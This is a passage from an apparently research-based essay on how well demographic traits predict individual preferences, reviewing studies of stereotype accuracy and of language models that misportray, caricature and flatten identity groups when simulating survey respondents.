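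Such results don't contradict the small percentages of explained variance, because the two kinds of guess run in opposite directions. Suppose older and younger people differ slightly in each of many tastes, by a fifth of a standard deviation. Age then explains only 1 per cent of the variance in any one taste, and knowing it reduces the typical error by half a per cent. But somebody who knows many of a person's tastes can combine them to guess her age. With two groups of equal size, and tastes that follow bell curves and are unrelated within each group, the best guess is right with probability

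Φ(d × √k / 2)

Here k is the number of tastes, d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations, and Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With d at 0.2, guessing a person's group from one taste is right 54 per cent of the time. Accuracy rises to 69 per cent with 25 tastes, 84 per cent with 100 and 98 per cent with 400. Real tastes overlap, since people who like one historical drama tend to like others, so accuracy rises more slowly in practice.

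Each of a person's tastes adds evidence about the same fact, her age. When we instead use her age to predict 400 different tastes, it is the only evidence we have for each one, and it is equally weak for all of them. So a company that can tell customers' ages from their viewing histories with near certainty has not shown that age is a good guide to what any of them will enjoy. The viewing histories it already has are a much better guide.

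### Identities that are close to opinions

The largest figure in Hu and Collier's study is for voting. In the 2012 election data, persona variables explained 72 per cent of the variance in which presidential candidate people chose, and Hu and Collier suggest that political polarisation had made votes more predictable. But those variables included attitudes and behaviour as well as demographics, so the figure is poor evidence for what age, sex and race could predict on their own. Someone who says she is a conservative and approves of tax cuts has already reported some of her political opinions, so it is not surprising that her vote is predictable.

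Political identity is partly a summary of a person's opinions, and people can choose or change it because of what they think. It therefore works much more like information about the individual than like a demographic prior, even though conservatives, for example, are also a group. Bertrand and Kamenica found that the social attitudes of American liberals and conservatives grew further apart over four decades, while most of the other differences they measured changed little. An assistant that treats political identity as a demographic attribute will overestimate how well demographics predict what people want.

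How well religion predicts what a person wants varies, because for some people it is a family background they never think about, while for others it determines what they eat and whether they would consider divorce. You learn less about the stranger in Poland from knowing that she is Catholic than from knowing that she goes to Mass every morning, which is evidence of what she personally cares about.

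*Endogenous Partitions* instead forms groups from people's opinions, using answers to the World Values Survey from 81 countries. It sorts people into a few groups so as to minimise disagreement within each group, measured by the distance between members' answers. This reduces disagreement within groups about ten times as much as sorting people by a fixed trait such as gender. In the United States, the resulting groups differ mostly in their religious and moral values. The comparison favours the opinion-based groups, because the method builds them from the same answers it uses to judge them. But it shows that people fall into groups with similar opinions that the usual demographic categories largely miss.

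### The case for accurate stereotypes

An assistant can take group averages from surveys. Waiters, shopkeepers and most other people rely instead on common beliefs about groups, and psychologists have argued for decades about how accurate those beliefs are.

Lee Jussim is the best-known defender of stereotype accuracy. In *Stereotype (In)Accuracy in Perceptions of Groups and Individuals*, Jussim, Crawford and Rubinstein (2015) review studies that compare people's beliefs about groups with census figures, school results or the groups' descriptions of themselves. For stereotypes about race and gender, the correlation between the average belief and these measures was mostly above 0.5. The average effect in social psychology is a correlation of about 0.2, so Jussim calls stereotype accuracy one of the largest effects in the field. He accepts that some stereotypes are inaccurate, including beliefs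 about national character.

How accurate people seem depends a lot on how accuracy is measured. A correlation shows whether people know which differences are large and which are small, but it doesn't detect exaggeration. If older viewers really rate dramas, documentaries and quiz shows 10, 6 and 2 points higher than younger ones do, and people believe the gaps are 30, 18 and 6, the correlation is a perfect 1. Yet people believe every gap is three times its real size, which in the earlier worked example would make predictions worse than ignoring the group. Jussim therefore also compares the numbers directly, and counts a belief as accurate if it is within 10 percentage points of the truth. That standard is sensible for common traits but lenient for rare tastes, since an estimate of 24 per cent counts as accurate when the true figure is 15 per cent.

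Averaging many people's guesses cancels out their individual mistakes, so a shared stereotype is usually more accurate than the beliefs of the individuals who share it. In *Stereotypes of Age Differences in Personality Traits*, Chan and colleagues (2012) asked 3,323 people in 26 countries to describe typical adolescents, adults and old people. The average descriptions correlated strongly with real age differences in personality, though they tended to exaggerate them. Individual participants' beliefs were considerably less accurate. The stranger in the restaurant has to deal with one waiter's idea of older women, which may be much less accurate than the average of many waiters' ideas.

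Bian and Cimpian (2017), in *Are Stereotypes Accurate?*, object that such studies may measure the wrong thing. Researchers typically ask for percentages or ratings, but people often hold stereotypes as generic statements, such as "older women like historical dramas". People accept some of these statements on the strength of very few cases. Most would agree that mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus, although hardly any mosquitoes do. Somebody might therefore give a researcher a reasonable percentage and still take it for granted that the next older woman they meet loves historical dramas.

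Most of this research also concerns personality, achievement and census facts, and much less of it concerns tastes and opinions. Its results may not apply to those, because a shopkeeper can see roughly how old his customers are but may never learn what they like to watch.

### National character and party supporters

Terracciano and colleagues (2005), in *National Character Does Not Reflect Mean Personality Trait Levels in 49 Cultures*, asked 3,989 people to describe the typical member of their own culture. They compared the descriptions with personality questionnaires that members of each culture had filled in about themselves or people they knew. Participants within each culture largely agreed about the typical member, but their descriptions had essentially no relation to the measured averages. Agreement about a group is therefore weak evidence that the shared description is accurate, even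 when the people who agree are members of the group.

Terracciano's result may partly reflect how the questionnaires work. When people rate how punctual they are, they may compare themselves with their neighbours, in which case people in a very punctual country will rate themselves as average. Heine, Buchtel and Norenzayan (2008), in *What Do Cross-National Comparisons of Personality Traits Tell Us?*, looked at behaviour instead, including the accuracy of public clocks and the speed of postal workers. These measures matched countries' reputations for conscientiousness better than they matched people's ratings of themselves. This leaves some doubt about Terracciano's result for conscientiousness, but it would take similar evidence on many other traits to show that reputations for national character are accurate in general. Comparisons with neighbours need not distort value surveys in the same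 way. Fischer and Schwartz checked for this effect in their data on values and ruled it out as an explanation of their results.

People generally know the direction of the differences between political groups but overestimate their size. In *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives*, Graham, Nosek and Haidt (2012) had 2,212 Americans answer a questionnaire about moral values, either for themselves or as a typical liberal or conservative would. Participants knew that liberals put more weight on compassion and fairness, and conservatives on loyalty, authority and purity, but they overestimated these differences when describing their own side as well as the other. The study is more relevant to guessing preferences than most research on stereotype accuracy, because it deals with values and compares beliefs about the groups with what the groups themselves report.

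Beliefs about who supports each party can be much further off. Ahler and Sood (2018), in *The Parties in Our Heads*, asked Americans what share of each party's supporters belonged to various groups. On average, respondents thought that 32 per cent of Democrats were lesbian, gay, bisexual or transgender (the real figure was about 6 per cent) and that 38 per cent of Republicans earned more than $250,000 a year (about 2 per cent did). Both guesses fail Jussim's 10-point test badly, though they are right about the direction, since each group is more common in that party than in the other.

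People tend to overestimate small percentages of any kind, but Ahler and Sood's experiments suggested that this doesn't fully explain people's errors about who supports each party, because the errors were specific to the parties. The errors also affected what people believed about supporters' opinions. When Ahler and Sood told participants the real make-up of the opposing party, they came to see its supporters as less extreme.

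### How a true difference becomes a false picture

*Stereotypes* (Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues, 2016) offers a mathematical explanation for errors of this kind. It builds on a proposal by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that people judge how common something is partly by how typical it seems. In the model, people think of a group by comparing it with another group. The types of people that come to mind most easily are those much more common in the first group than in the second, even if they are rare in both. People then overestimate how common those types are.

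One simple version of the model is

believed share of a type ∝ true share × (true share / share in the comparison group)^θ

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the results must be scaled to add up to 100 per cent. θ (theta) measures how strongly the comparison distorts people's beliefs, which are accurate when θ is 0. The table applies the formula to invented figures for viewers' favourite kinds of film, with θ set to 1.

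| Favourite kind of film | Older viewers | Younger viewers | Ratio | Believed share among older viewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy | 40% | 40% | 1.0 | 31% |
| Crime | 35% | 30% | 1.2 | 31% |
| Historical drama | 15% | 5% | 3.0 | 35% |
| Horror | 10% | 25% | 0.4 | 3% |

Only 15 per cent of older viewers like historical drama best, but that is three times the share among younger viewers. People triple the weight they give historical drama because of this ratio, and so come to think of it as the typical older viewer's favourite. Someone who acts on this belief and recommends a historical drama will match the favourite of 15 per cent of older viewers, while recommending a comedy would match the favourite of 40 per cent. Comedy is the most popular choice in both age groups, so a person who ignored age would do better.

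A weaker distortion can also do harm. With θ at one half, people believe that 24 per cent of older viewers prefer historical dramas, so they still rank comedy first but exaggerate the difference. When two groups have bell curves of equal width, the formula pushes each group's believed average away from the other's by θ times the real gap. With θ at one half, people believe the averages of 60 and 50 in the earlier example are 65 and 45. This is the limit of twice the real gap. With any stronger distortion, people who use the stereotype guess how much someone likes historical dramas less accurately than if they ignored the groups, even though they are right that older viewers like them more.

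The model also predicts that people's beliefs about a group will change with the group they compare it to. Suppose they compare these older viewers with older viewers in another country, of whom 30 per cent prefer historical dramas, 30 per cent comedies, 25 per cent crime films and 15 per cent horror. With θ at 1, the believed share of historical-drama lovers falls from 35 per cent to 6 per cent, although nobody's taste has changed. Bordalo and colleagues found such shifts in laboratory experiments when they kept a made-up group the same and varied the comparison group. They also found that the model fitted data on political beliefs, where people erred towards the positions that most distinguished each side.

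This account explains the findings of Graham and colleagues better than simple hostility does, since people exaggerated the views of their own side too. But the findings don't rule out other causes. News programmes and social media show unusually committed partisans from both sides, and a viewer who generalised from them would make similar mistakes. The model explains beliefs about national character less well. It always starts from a real difference and enlarges it, so it can't easily explain a shared belief that is unrelated to the measured facts.

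### Telling a wrong belief from a right one

Phelps's theory of statistical discrimination, as Aigner and Cain set it out, assumes that employers are right about each group on average. The evidence on stereotypes makes that assumption risky. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) found that fewer than 7 per cent of empirical economics papers on discrimination considered that people might have false beliefs about groups. Ignoring this possibility leads researchers to misdiagnose discrimination, because very different causes can produce the same behaviour.

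Suppose a bookseller scores how strongly to recommend historical novels to each customer. Whenever an older and a younger customer have given such a novel the same rating, he gives the older customer a score 5 points higher. He weights a customer's own rating and the average for their age group equally, so if he believes the group averages differ by 10 points, the scores differ by 5. There are at least three possible explanations for the 5-point difference.

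| Explanation | Real gap between the groups | Gap he believes in | Extra points he adds regardless of enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate statistical discrimination | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Inaccurate statistical discrimination | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Taste-based discrimination | 0 | 0 | 5 |

In the last case, the bookseller knows that older customers enjoy these novels no more than others do, but he thinks historical novels suit their age. A researcher who sees only his recommendations can't tell which of the three explanations is correct, because each produces the same 5 points.

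Knowing how much the customers enjoyed the books helps distinguish the cases. In the first case, older and younger customers with the same score enjoy them equally on average. In the other two, older customers enjoy them 5 points less than younger customers with the same score. But this doesn't show whether the difference comes from a false belief or the bookseller's own taste. It also doesn't prove that his belief is accurate in the first case. His scores would match the customers' enjoyment just as well if the real gap were 10 points and he believed there was none, but added 5 points because he thought the novels suited older people.

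Researchers therefore need evidence about what people believe. They can ask the bookseller how much he thinks each group likes historical novels and compare his answer with the facts. They can also give him the correct figures and see whether his recommendations change. If the problem was a false belief and he accepts the figures, the extra 5 points should disappear. If instead he thinks older people ought to read historical novels, the figures will make no difference.

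## Do language models portray groups as their members would?

Language models learn about groups from text, while waiters and booksellers learn about them from customers, acquaintances and the news. *Out of One, Many* proposed that researchers could use a single model to study the attitudes of many groups, including combinations such as Black immigrants or female Republicans. This would work best if the model had learned each group's views from its members. But outsiders also write about groups, so a model answering as a blind person may give the answers a sighted person imagines a blind person would give. A portrayal that resembles what outsiders say about a group more than what its members say is called a misportrayal.

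### Members, outsiders and models

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) tested for misportrayal with 3,200 participants in the United States and 16 identities based on race, gender, race and gender together, age, or disability. Members of each group answered questions as themselves, and outsiders answered as they imagined a member would. Four models from 2023 (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, and two small open models, Llama 2 and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored) also answered as members, using the prompt "Speak from the perspective of [identity] living in America." Members, outsiders and each model gave 100 answers to each question for each group.

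Participants and models gave free-form answers. One question was about what it is like to belong to the group in American society today. Two others were about opinions on political topics such as immigration or healthcare, which Wang and colleagues chose because survey answers on them differed most between the groups. Some groups also judged whether messages were toxic or rephrased a text more positively. Only the political questions directly concern preferences.

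Wang and colleagues deleted words that named the identity, such as "woman", then checked whether each model's answers were closer to the members' answers or to the outsiders' imitations. They used six measures, each based on shared words, similarity of meaning or the answers' position on a five-point scale. With four models, this gave 24 comparisons for the question about life in America and 48 for the two political questions. The table shows the number of comparisons in which the model's answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations.

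| Identity in the prompt | Life in America | Political opinions |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 of 24 | 15 of 48 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 of 24 | 27 of 48 |
| Non-binary person | 16 of 24 | 32 of 48 |
| Member of Generation Z | no clear pattern | 27 of 48 |
| Woman | no clear pattern | 26 of 48 |

Wang and colleagues report no such pattern across the four models for the other 11 identities. These were Black people, Asian people, men, Black men, Black women, White men, White women, millennials, Baby Boomers, people with ADD or ADHD, and people without disabilities. They found no misportrayal of any group in the tasks about judging or rephrasing texts, because the answers hardly depended on identity.

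Finding no effect doesn't prove that a model spoke like the group's members. For many groups, outsiders' imitations did not differ significantly from members' own answers, so the test had little difference to detect. It had a better chance of finding misportrayal for Black people and Black women, where imitations and members' answers differed more clearly. The positive results also need some caution. All six measures use the same answers, so the 18 positive results out of 24 are not 18 independent findings.

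When GPT-4 answered the question about immigration policy as a person with impaired vision, it wrote largely about eyesight, such as being unable to see the crowds at the border or the faces of people seeking entry.

Wang and colleagues trace misportrayal to the training data. Online text rarely reveals its author's identity, so a model has little opportunity to connect opinions with the kind of people who hold them. A text that mentions a blind person may well have a sighted author. This could explain why some groups fared worse than others. Outsiders often write about non-binary people and people with impaired vision, and they also write much of the text that calls somebody White, because White Americans seldom mention their own race. Although it fits the results, this is only a hypothesis, and it doesn't explain why White personas sounded much less like outsiders' imitations on politics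 than on life in America.

As a partial remedy, Wang and colleagues told the models to speak as Darnell Pierre or Ebony Washington instead of as a Black man or a Black woman, because names often appear next to text that their owners wrote. This often brought the answers closer to those of Black participants, though differences remained, and there were exceptions, such as Llama 2's answers as Black men. Names helped less for White men and women. The method can't be used for impaired vision or non-binary gender, because a name doesn't reveal either.

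The experiment with names fits the explanation based on training data, but it also fits a simpler one. The outsiders and the models both had to play a person about whom they knew one fact, while the members only had to answer the question. Anyone playing such a person is likely to exaggerate the importance of that fact. A name doesn't state such a fact outright, so it may lead to less exaggeration. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on text with and without information about who wrote it.

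### Caricature

An answer that overemphasizes an identity also exaggerates the differences between groups. Wang and colleagues found that the models exaggerated these differences even more than the human outsiders did. When GPT-4 commented on a friend's post about moving to another planet, its replies as a Black woman included "Hey girl!" and "Hey sis", and its replies as a White man included "Hey buddy".

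Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, had already developed a way to measure caricature in free text. They define a caricature as a portrayal that makes its subject easy to recognise by exaggerating the subject's distinctive features. Their test compares three sets of 100 texts from the same model. In one example, the first set portrays a "person" talking about computers and electronics, the second a non-binary person talking about no particular topic, and the third a non-binary person talking about computers and electronics.

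The test first checks for individuation, or whether the persona makes a recognisable difference. A simple classifier tries to tell the non-binary person's texts about computers from the unspecified person's. If it does no better than chance, the persona has made no recognisable difference and the texts can't be a caricature. High accuracy alone doesn't show caricature, because groups may really have different things to say about a topic.

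The next step measures exaggeration. Cheng and colleagues find the words that are typical of the persona without a topic and those that are typical of the topic without a persona. They represent both sets of words as points in a space where similar meanings lie close together, and draw an axis from the topic's words to the persona's words. Each set of texts gets a score, s, for how far it leans towards the persona's end. The measure is

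exaggeration = (s(persona and topic) − s(topic only)) / (s(persona only) − s(topic only))

A value of 0 means the non-binary person talks about computers as anybody would. A value of 1 means the texts are as much about being non-binary as they would be without the topic of computers. For example, scores of −0.1 for the topic alone, 0.3 for the persona alone and 0.2 for both together would give 0.3/0.4, or 0.75.

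Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 was most prone to caricature when it simulated political groups and marginalised racial and ethnic groups, and when the topic was general and uncontroversial. A specific or disputed question may give the model something to write about besides the persona. In the example about computers, the texts it wrote as a non-binary person were mainly about identity and activism, while those it wrote as an unspecified person were about computers.

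CoMPosT uses no human answers, so it can't show whether a difference is larger than the real one. It compares the model's simulation of a group with its simulation of an unspecified person, who, as Cheng and colleagues note, tends to be Western, White and male. Zhong and colleagues' ratio tests exaggeration more directly because it includes human answers. CoMPosT is useful for open-ended text where no human answers exist.

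The more recent *A Tale of Two Identities* (Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues, 2026) does include human texts. It asked 126 Americans six questions about themselves, their typical day, their values and their hopes, which produced 756 texts. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 then answered the same questions as synthetic counterparts of these people. The prompts gave four different amounts of demographic detail, from race alone to a profile that included age, gender, occupation, nationality and relationship status. Using three models and four kinds of prompt for each person produced 1,512 synthetic personas.

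The participants' most distinctive words were much the same in every racial group, and included "people", "work", "like" and "time". Those in the synthetic personas of minority groups included "heritage", "resilience", "vibrant" and, for Hispanic personas, "abuela" (grandmother). White personas had fewer such markers and used words like "town" and "hiking". Some emphasis on race is to be expected when a prompt contains only a person's race, because the model has little else to write about, but race remained the dominant theme even when the prompt gave the full profile.

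The synthetic personas were also too positive. On an automatic measure of how positive a text is, Hispanic personas averaged 0.81 and Hispanic participants 0.48. *The Impostor is Among Us* (2025) compared ten AI-generated personas with ten written by specialists in human-computer interaction who had little experience of writing personas. Human readers found the AI-generated ones clearer and more informative, but also more positive and more stereotypical.

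Models that write cheerful self-descriptions for members of a group may still rate that group unfavourably. *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates* (Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues, ICML 2026) compared five open models with 193 human raters on stereotypes about 50 groups, each a combination of several identities. The models rated historically marginalised groups, such as Black, gay and transgender women, more negatively than the human raters did, and White, heterosexual, cisgender men more positively. The models' ratings differed from the human ratings by 1.5 to 2 times a baseline for variation within the human ratings. All five models also matched the human raters much less closely for some groups than for others, with disparities by race, disability, nationality, language and social class.

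This study compares models' output about a group with what people think of the group, rather than with what its members say about themselves, so it does not measure misportrayal. The models failed to reproduce even the stereotypes that people hold. An assistant may therefore write warmly in a group's voice while relying on a lower opinion of the group than most people have, although neither study tested the same model on both tasks.

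### Flattening

Simulated members of a group can also resemble each other too closely. Wang and colleagues found this in all four models, on every question and for almost every group, by nearly all of their measures of variety. In 100 answers to a question, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to cover only three points on a five-point scale. When asked about being non-binary, the models often wrote about how hard it is when others ignore their pronouns. Human participants gave more varied answers, and one explained that he used both "he" and "they".

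The results from the five-point scale are the least reliable, because participants placed their own answers on it while GPT-3.5 classified the models' answers. If GPT-3.5 avoided the ends of the scale, the models' answers would look less varied than they were. But the measures based on the text of the answers also found less variety in the models' answers.

The models were supposed to speak as 100 different members of a group, so their narrow range is also not the harmless kind that comes from making a best guess for each person.

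Language models portray some groups as less varied than others. In *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024) had GPT-3.5 write 52,000 short texts about African, Asian, Hispanic and White American men and women. The texts covered 13 formats, including biographies, romances and horror stories, with 500 texts for each group in each format. Lee and colleagues then measured how similar the texts about the same group were to one another.

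Texts about African Americans were more alike than texts about White Americans by 0.33 standard deviations. The difference was 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans. If the similarities follow bell curves, two random texts about African Americans are more alike than two random texts about White Americans about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no difference. Texts about women were more alike than texts about men by only 0.04 standard deviations, and among Asian and White Americans the direction of this gender difference depended on how Lee and colleagues measured similarity.

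Lee and colleagues call this homogeneity bias, and compare it to psychologists' finding that people see socially subordinate groups as more uniform than dominant ones. GPT-3.5 wrote about hardship more often when the characters belonged to a minority. That explains part of the result, but texts about minority characters were still more alike when Lee and colleagues compared only texts about hardship, or only texts about other topics. The study shows that the model treated groups unequally, but it has no human texts for comparison, so it can't show how much each portrayal understated the group's real variety.

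### Why do the answers vary so little?

Wang and colleagues attribute flattening to how developers train language models. During training, a model predicts the next piece of a text, and its penalty is larger the less probability it gave to what actually came next. Wang and colleagues argue that this penalty, called cross-entropy loss, rewards the most likely answer and discourages a wide range of answers.

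This isn't what the loss does on average. Suppose that a certain sentence about favourite films continues with "drama" in 60 per cent of texts and with "comedy" in 40 per cent. The average loss is

loss = −Σ p(x) × log q(x)

where p(x) is the real share of continuation x, q(x) is the probability that the model gives it, and Σ adds up the continuations. With natural logarithms, a model that gives "drama" 60 per cent has an average loss of 0.67. A model that gives it 95 per cent has a loss of 1.23, because it pays heavily whenever the text says "comedy". A model that is certain of "drama" has an infinite loss. The loss is smallest when the model's probabilities equal the real shares, so cross-entropy training penalises flattening.

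The training data could still produce a flat portrayal, because models are trained to match texts rather than people. If most texts that mention an older woman's taste in films describe her as loving costume dramas, a model that fits those texts perfectly will give older women a narrow range of tastes. Lee and colleagues suggest that homogeneity bias may arise because the data contain fewer texts about some groups, or describe them mostly through a few stereotypical traits. Both suggestions are speculative, because outsiders can't inspect the training data of models like GPT-3.5.

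Another possible cause is decoding, the step in which a program turns the model's probabilities into words. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 1 the probabilities stay as they are. At 0.5 a 60 per cent chance of "drama" becomes 69 per cent, and near 0 the program always picks "drama". Answers are less varied at a low temperature, but that can't explain the results of Wang and colleagues, who used a temperature of 1.

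They also tried raising GPT-4's temperature, with little success. At 1.4, the model produced nonsense. Its phrases were more varied than the human ones, but its answers were still less varied on the three other measures. A higher temperature makes all unlikely words more likely, including nonsensical ones, while people with unusual opinions express them in ordinary words.

Preference tuning is a more plausible cause. After the initial training, developers usually adjust a model to produce answers that people or another model rate highly. In a common version of the method, the ideal tuned model multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales the results, where r is the answer's rating and β controls how far the tuned model may move from the original. Suppose "drama" has a rating one point higher than "comedy", and β is 0.5. The probability of "drama" then rises from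 60 to 92 per cent. A modest preference among the raters is enough to remove most of the variety, and the ratings don't reward a model for varying its answers from one occasion to the next.

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models*, compared ten open models with and without preference tuning. In one task, the models chose the colour they associated with a word such as "chalk" or "obligation". In another, they judged which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third. Tuning mostly reduced variety or left it unchanged, except in Google's Gemma models at some temperatures. But the untuned versions were nearly always less varied than people too. So preference tuning seems to worsen flattening but not to be its only cause, at least in these tasks, which differ from questions about political opinions or tastes in film.

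Wizard Vicuna Uncensored is weaker evidence that preference tuning isn't the only cause. Its developer removed moralising answers from its tuning data, but it still gave flat answers in the study by Wang and colleagues. However, the tuning data was itself model-generated, so the flatness may come from whichever model wrote it.

Demographic labels are also a poor way to add variety to a model's responses. Murthy and colleagues found that unrelated or randomly shuffled text in the prompt increased variety more than personas did, though no method matched the variety of human responses. Wang and colleagues tested the case where a researcher only wants a wide range of reactions, for instance to a new product. Most models gave the widest range when the prompts described random people by details such as a pet's name or a favourite meal, and every model could reach its widest range without prompts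 that mentioned race, gender, age or disability.

### Combinations of answers

A simulated population can have the right mix of answers to every question and still combine those answers in ways that real people rarely do. Suppose that half of a town goes to Mass every week and half approves of divorce. Of the whole town, 45 per cent go to Mass and disapprove of divorce, 45 per cent don't go and approve, and the other two combinations account for 5 per cent each. A program that draws the two answers independently will put 25 per cent of people in each combination. It gets the totals right for both questions, but half of its simulated people have combinations found in only a tenth of the town.

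Most studies would miss this error. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) reviewed 52 empirical papers that used language models in place of people. Of these, 35 checked only whether the average answer to each question was right, 11 checked the spread of answers, and 6 compared predictions with each participant's answers to several questions.

Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, introduced a measure that compares whole respondents. For each real person, they find the simulated person with the most similar set of answers and record how much the two sets differ. They then take the 95th percentile of these distances, which reflects the people who are hardest to match, and divide it by the same figure for matches between real people:

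respondent coverage gap = d(real to simulated) / d(real to other real people)

The result is close to 1 if the simulated people cover the population as well as another sample of real people would. A value of 1.25 means that the hardest people to match are about 25 per cent further from the nearest simulated person than from the nearest real one.

Kumagae and Kaneko took 100 questions from the United States part of the World Values Survey and 100 from the 2024 American National Election Studies. They tested six models: GPT-5.4 nano, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma 4 12B, gpt-oss-20b and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model simulated groups of 100 people with the same demographic profile, and received up to three of a simulated person's earlier answers before generating the next one.

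They compared the models with simple statistical programs. One drew each answer independently from the real totals for people with that profile, like the program in the example about Mass and divorce. Another used a Gaussian copula, which also reproduces how strongly the answers to each pair of questions are correlated.

| Source of the simulated people | World Values Survey | Election study |
|---|---|---|
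| Another sample of real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Independent answers | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |
| Six language models, with the totals for each question corrected | 1.13 to 1.15 | 1.18 to 1.23 |

The statistical programs had an advantage because they used the real answers of the people they were meant to match. Their results show how much of the gap a program can close with that information, but a pollster who already had it would have little need for a simulation. Even so, a program that treats each opinion as unrelated to the others covered the population better than all six models did. After their totals were corrected, the models did better than that program but not better than the copula, so wrong totals explain only part of their error.

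The models failed in different ways. Llama, Gemma and Gemini simulated people close to typical respondents and missed the unusual ones. Such simulations would leave out the retired translator with her Sichuan food, horror films and foreign newspapers. On the election study, the other three models produced many people unlike anyone in the real sample.

Some changes helped a little. In a smaller test on the election study, the stronger models GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better than the independent answers. Showing a model all of a simulated person's earlier answers reduced the gap in every case, but no setting did better than the copula. Changing the temperature between 0.1 and 1.5 moved a model's result by at most 0.033, which is further evidence that decoding isn't the main problem. Larger samples weren't enough either. The three models that generated 10,000 people for each profile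 still covered 100 real people less well than another 100 real people would have.

### Asking about the group instead

A model that portrays a group badly may still have accurate information about it. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) compared two ways of getting that information from GPT-4o mini. One was to ask the model to answer a survey question 20 times as a member of a group, and the other was to ask it once what percentage of the group would choose each answer. The comparison covered 20 groups defined by race, gender and ideology, and 84 political questions from a survey of about 60,000 Americans, which gave 1,680 cases.

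The direct question matched the real distribution more closely in 77.3 per cent of cases and estimated the group's average better in 72.7 per cent. The biggest improvement was in the spread. The 20 simulated members varied far too little and often all gave the same answer, while the directly estimated percentages were slightly too spread out. The average error in the standard deviation was about ten times as large for the simulated members as for the direct estimates. Simulation did better in some cases where nearly everybody in the real group agreed.

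GPT-4o mini could report that a group was divided, yet it gave nearly uniform answers when it responded as the group's members. Missing information about the group therefore can't be the main reason for the flattening in this test. The instructions may have contributed, because they required the model to write a justification before each simulated answer. In two models that Kumagae and Kaneko tested, more reasoning before each answer also made the simulated people more like typical respondents.

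The study used only one model, which may have seen summaries of the survey during training. The groups were also defined partly by ideology, which reveals some political opinions. Even so, for a pollster who wants to know how older women divide over a policy, the direct question is cheaper and probably better than simulation. The pollster would still need simulation to ask follow-up questions or learn which opinions go together.

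Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, reports another success with group-level predictions. Imam further trained an open model on more than 12 million published answer distributions from about 40 European countries. The model receives the national result for a question and predicts how a group, such as women or an age band, differs from it. In a test on recent opinion surveys, the model correctly predicted the direction of 84.3 per cent of the 382 differences between a group and its country that were too large to attribute to sampling noise. Guessing would get half right, and a simple statistical model based on each group's past differences got 76.8 per cent. Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 did about as well as Imam's model without this training, and they were more accurate on questions with new wording.

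Imam founded the company that sells a product based on this model. The training data are not public, so other researchers can't fully check the result. It is still plausible, because the general-purpose Claude models performed similarly on the same test.

The direction of a difference is easier to get right than its size, as research on human stereotypes also found. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) repeated an experiment on how people judge the accuracy of political headlines, with models in place of the participants. Some models reproduced the direction of the human results but exaggerated or distorted their size. Imam's model seems to avoid severe exaggeration, because its predictions were closer to the real answers than the national figures were, and badly inflated differences would have made the predictions less accurate.

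The improvement was small, however. If a pollster used the national result for every group in these surveys, an average of 7.2 per cent of a group's predicted answers would have to move to another option to match the group's real distribution. With the model's predictions, the average would be 6.5 per cent. Most of these European groups differ so little from their country as a whole that even good information about them adds little to the national figure.

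## Does a demographic profile help a language model predict one person?

To recommend a film to the stranger in Poland, an assistant has to predict what she likes, not how tastes vary among older Polish women. Facts such as age and education usually explain only a small share of the differences between people, so even perfect use of her profile would improve the prediction only a little. Several studies from 2026 tested whether language models achieve that improvement.

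### Seven models with and without profiles

Zhong and colleagues took 1,000 randomly chosen respondents and 55 questions, five on each of 11 subjects, from the World Values Survey. They put the questions to seven models under three conditions. In the first, each model received no information about the respondent and answered from its "general perspective", so it had a single set of default answers for everybody. In the second, the prompt contained a profile of the respondent with attributes such as age, education, occupation, continent and social class. In the third, the prompt replaced the profile with a conversation in which GPT-5, playing the respondent from the same profile, asked a chatbot for career or investment advice for up to five turns.

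Zhong and colleagues measure accuracy with an alignment score. For each person, they correlate the model's answers to the 55 questions with the person's own, then average the correlations over all 1,000 people. A score of 1 would mean that the model's answers rose and fell from question to question exactly in step with people's own answers.

The homogenization rate is the share of people whom the model places closer to the centre of their group than they really are. A group is everyone who shares an attribute, such as an age band, and its centre is the group's median answer to each question. For a human baseline, Zhong and colleagues compared each person with another randomly chosen member of the same group instead of with the model, and found a rate of about 50 per cent.

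In the table, the homogenization rates are averages over six attributes, and the dialogue results are averages over the two topics.

| Model | Alignment, no profile | Alignment, profile | Alignment, dialogue | Homogenization, profile | Homogenization, dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 28% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 55% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 69% | 47% |
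| QwQ 32B | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 67% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 80% | 40% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 81% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 83% | 72% |

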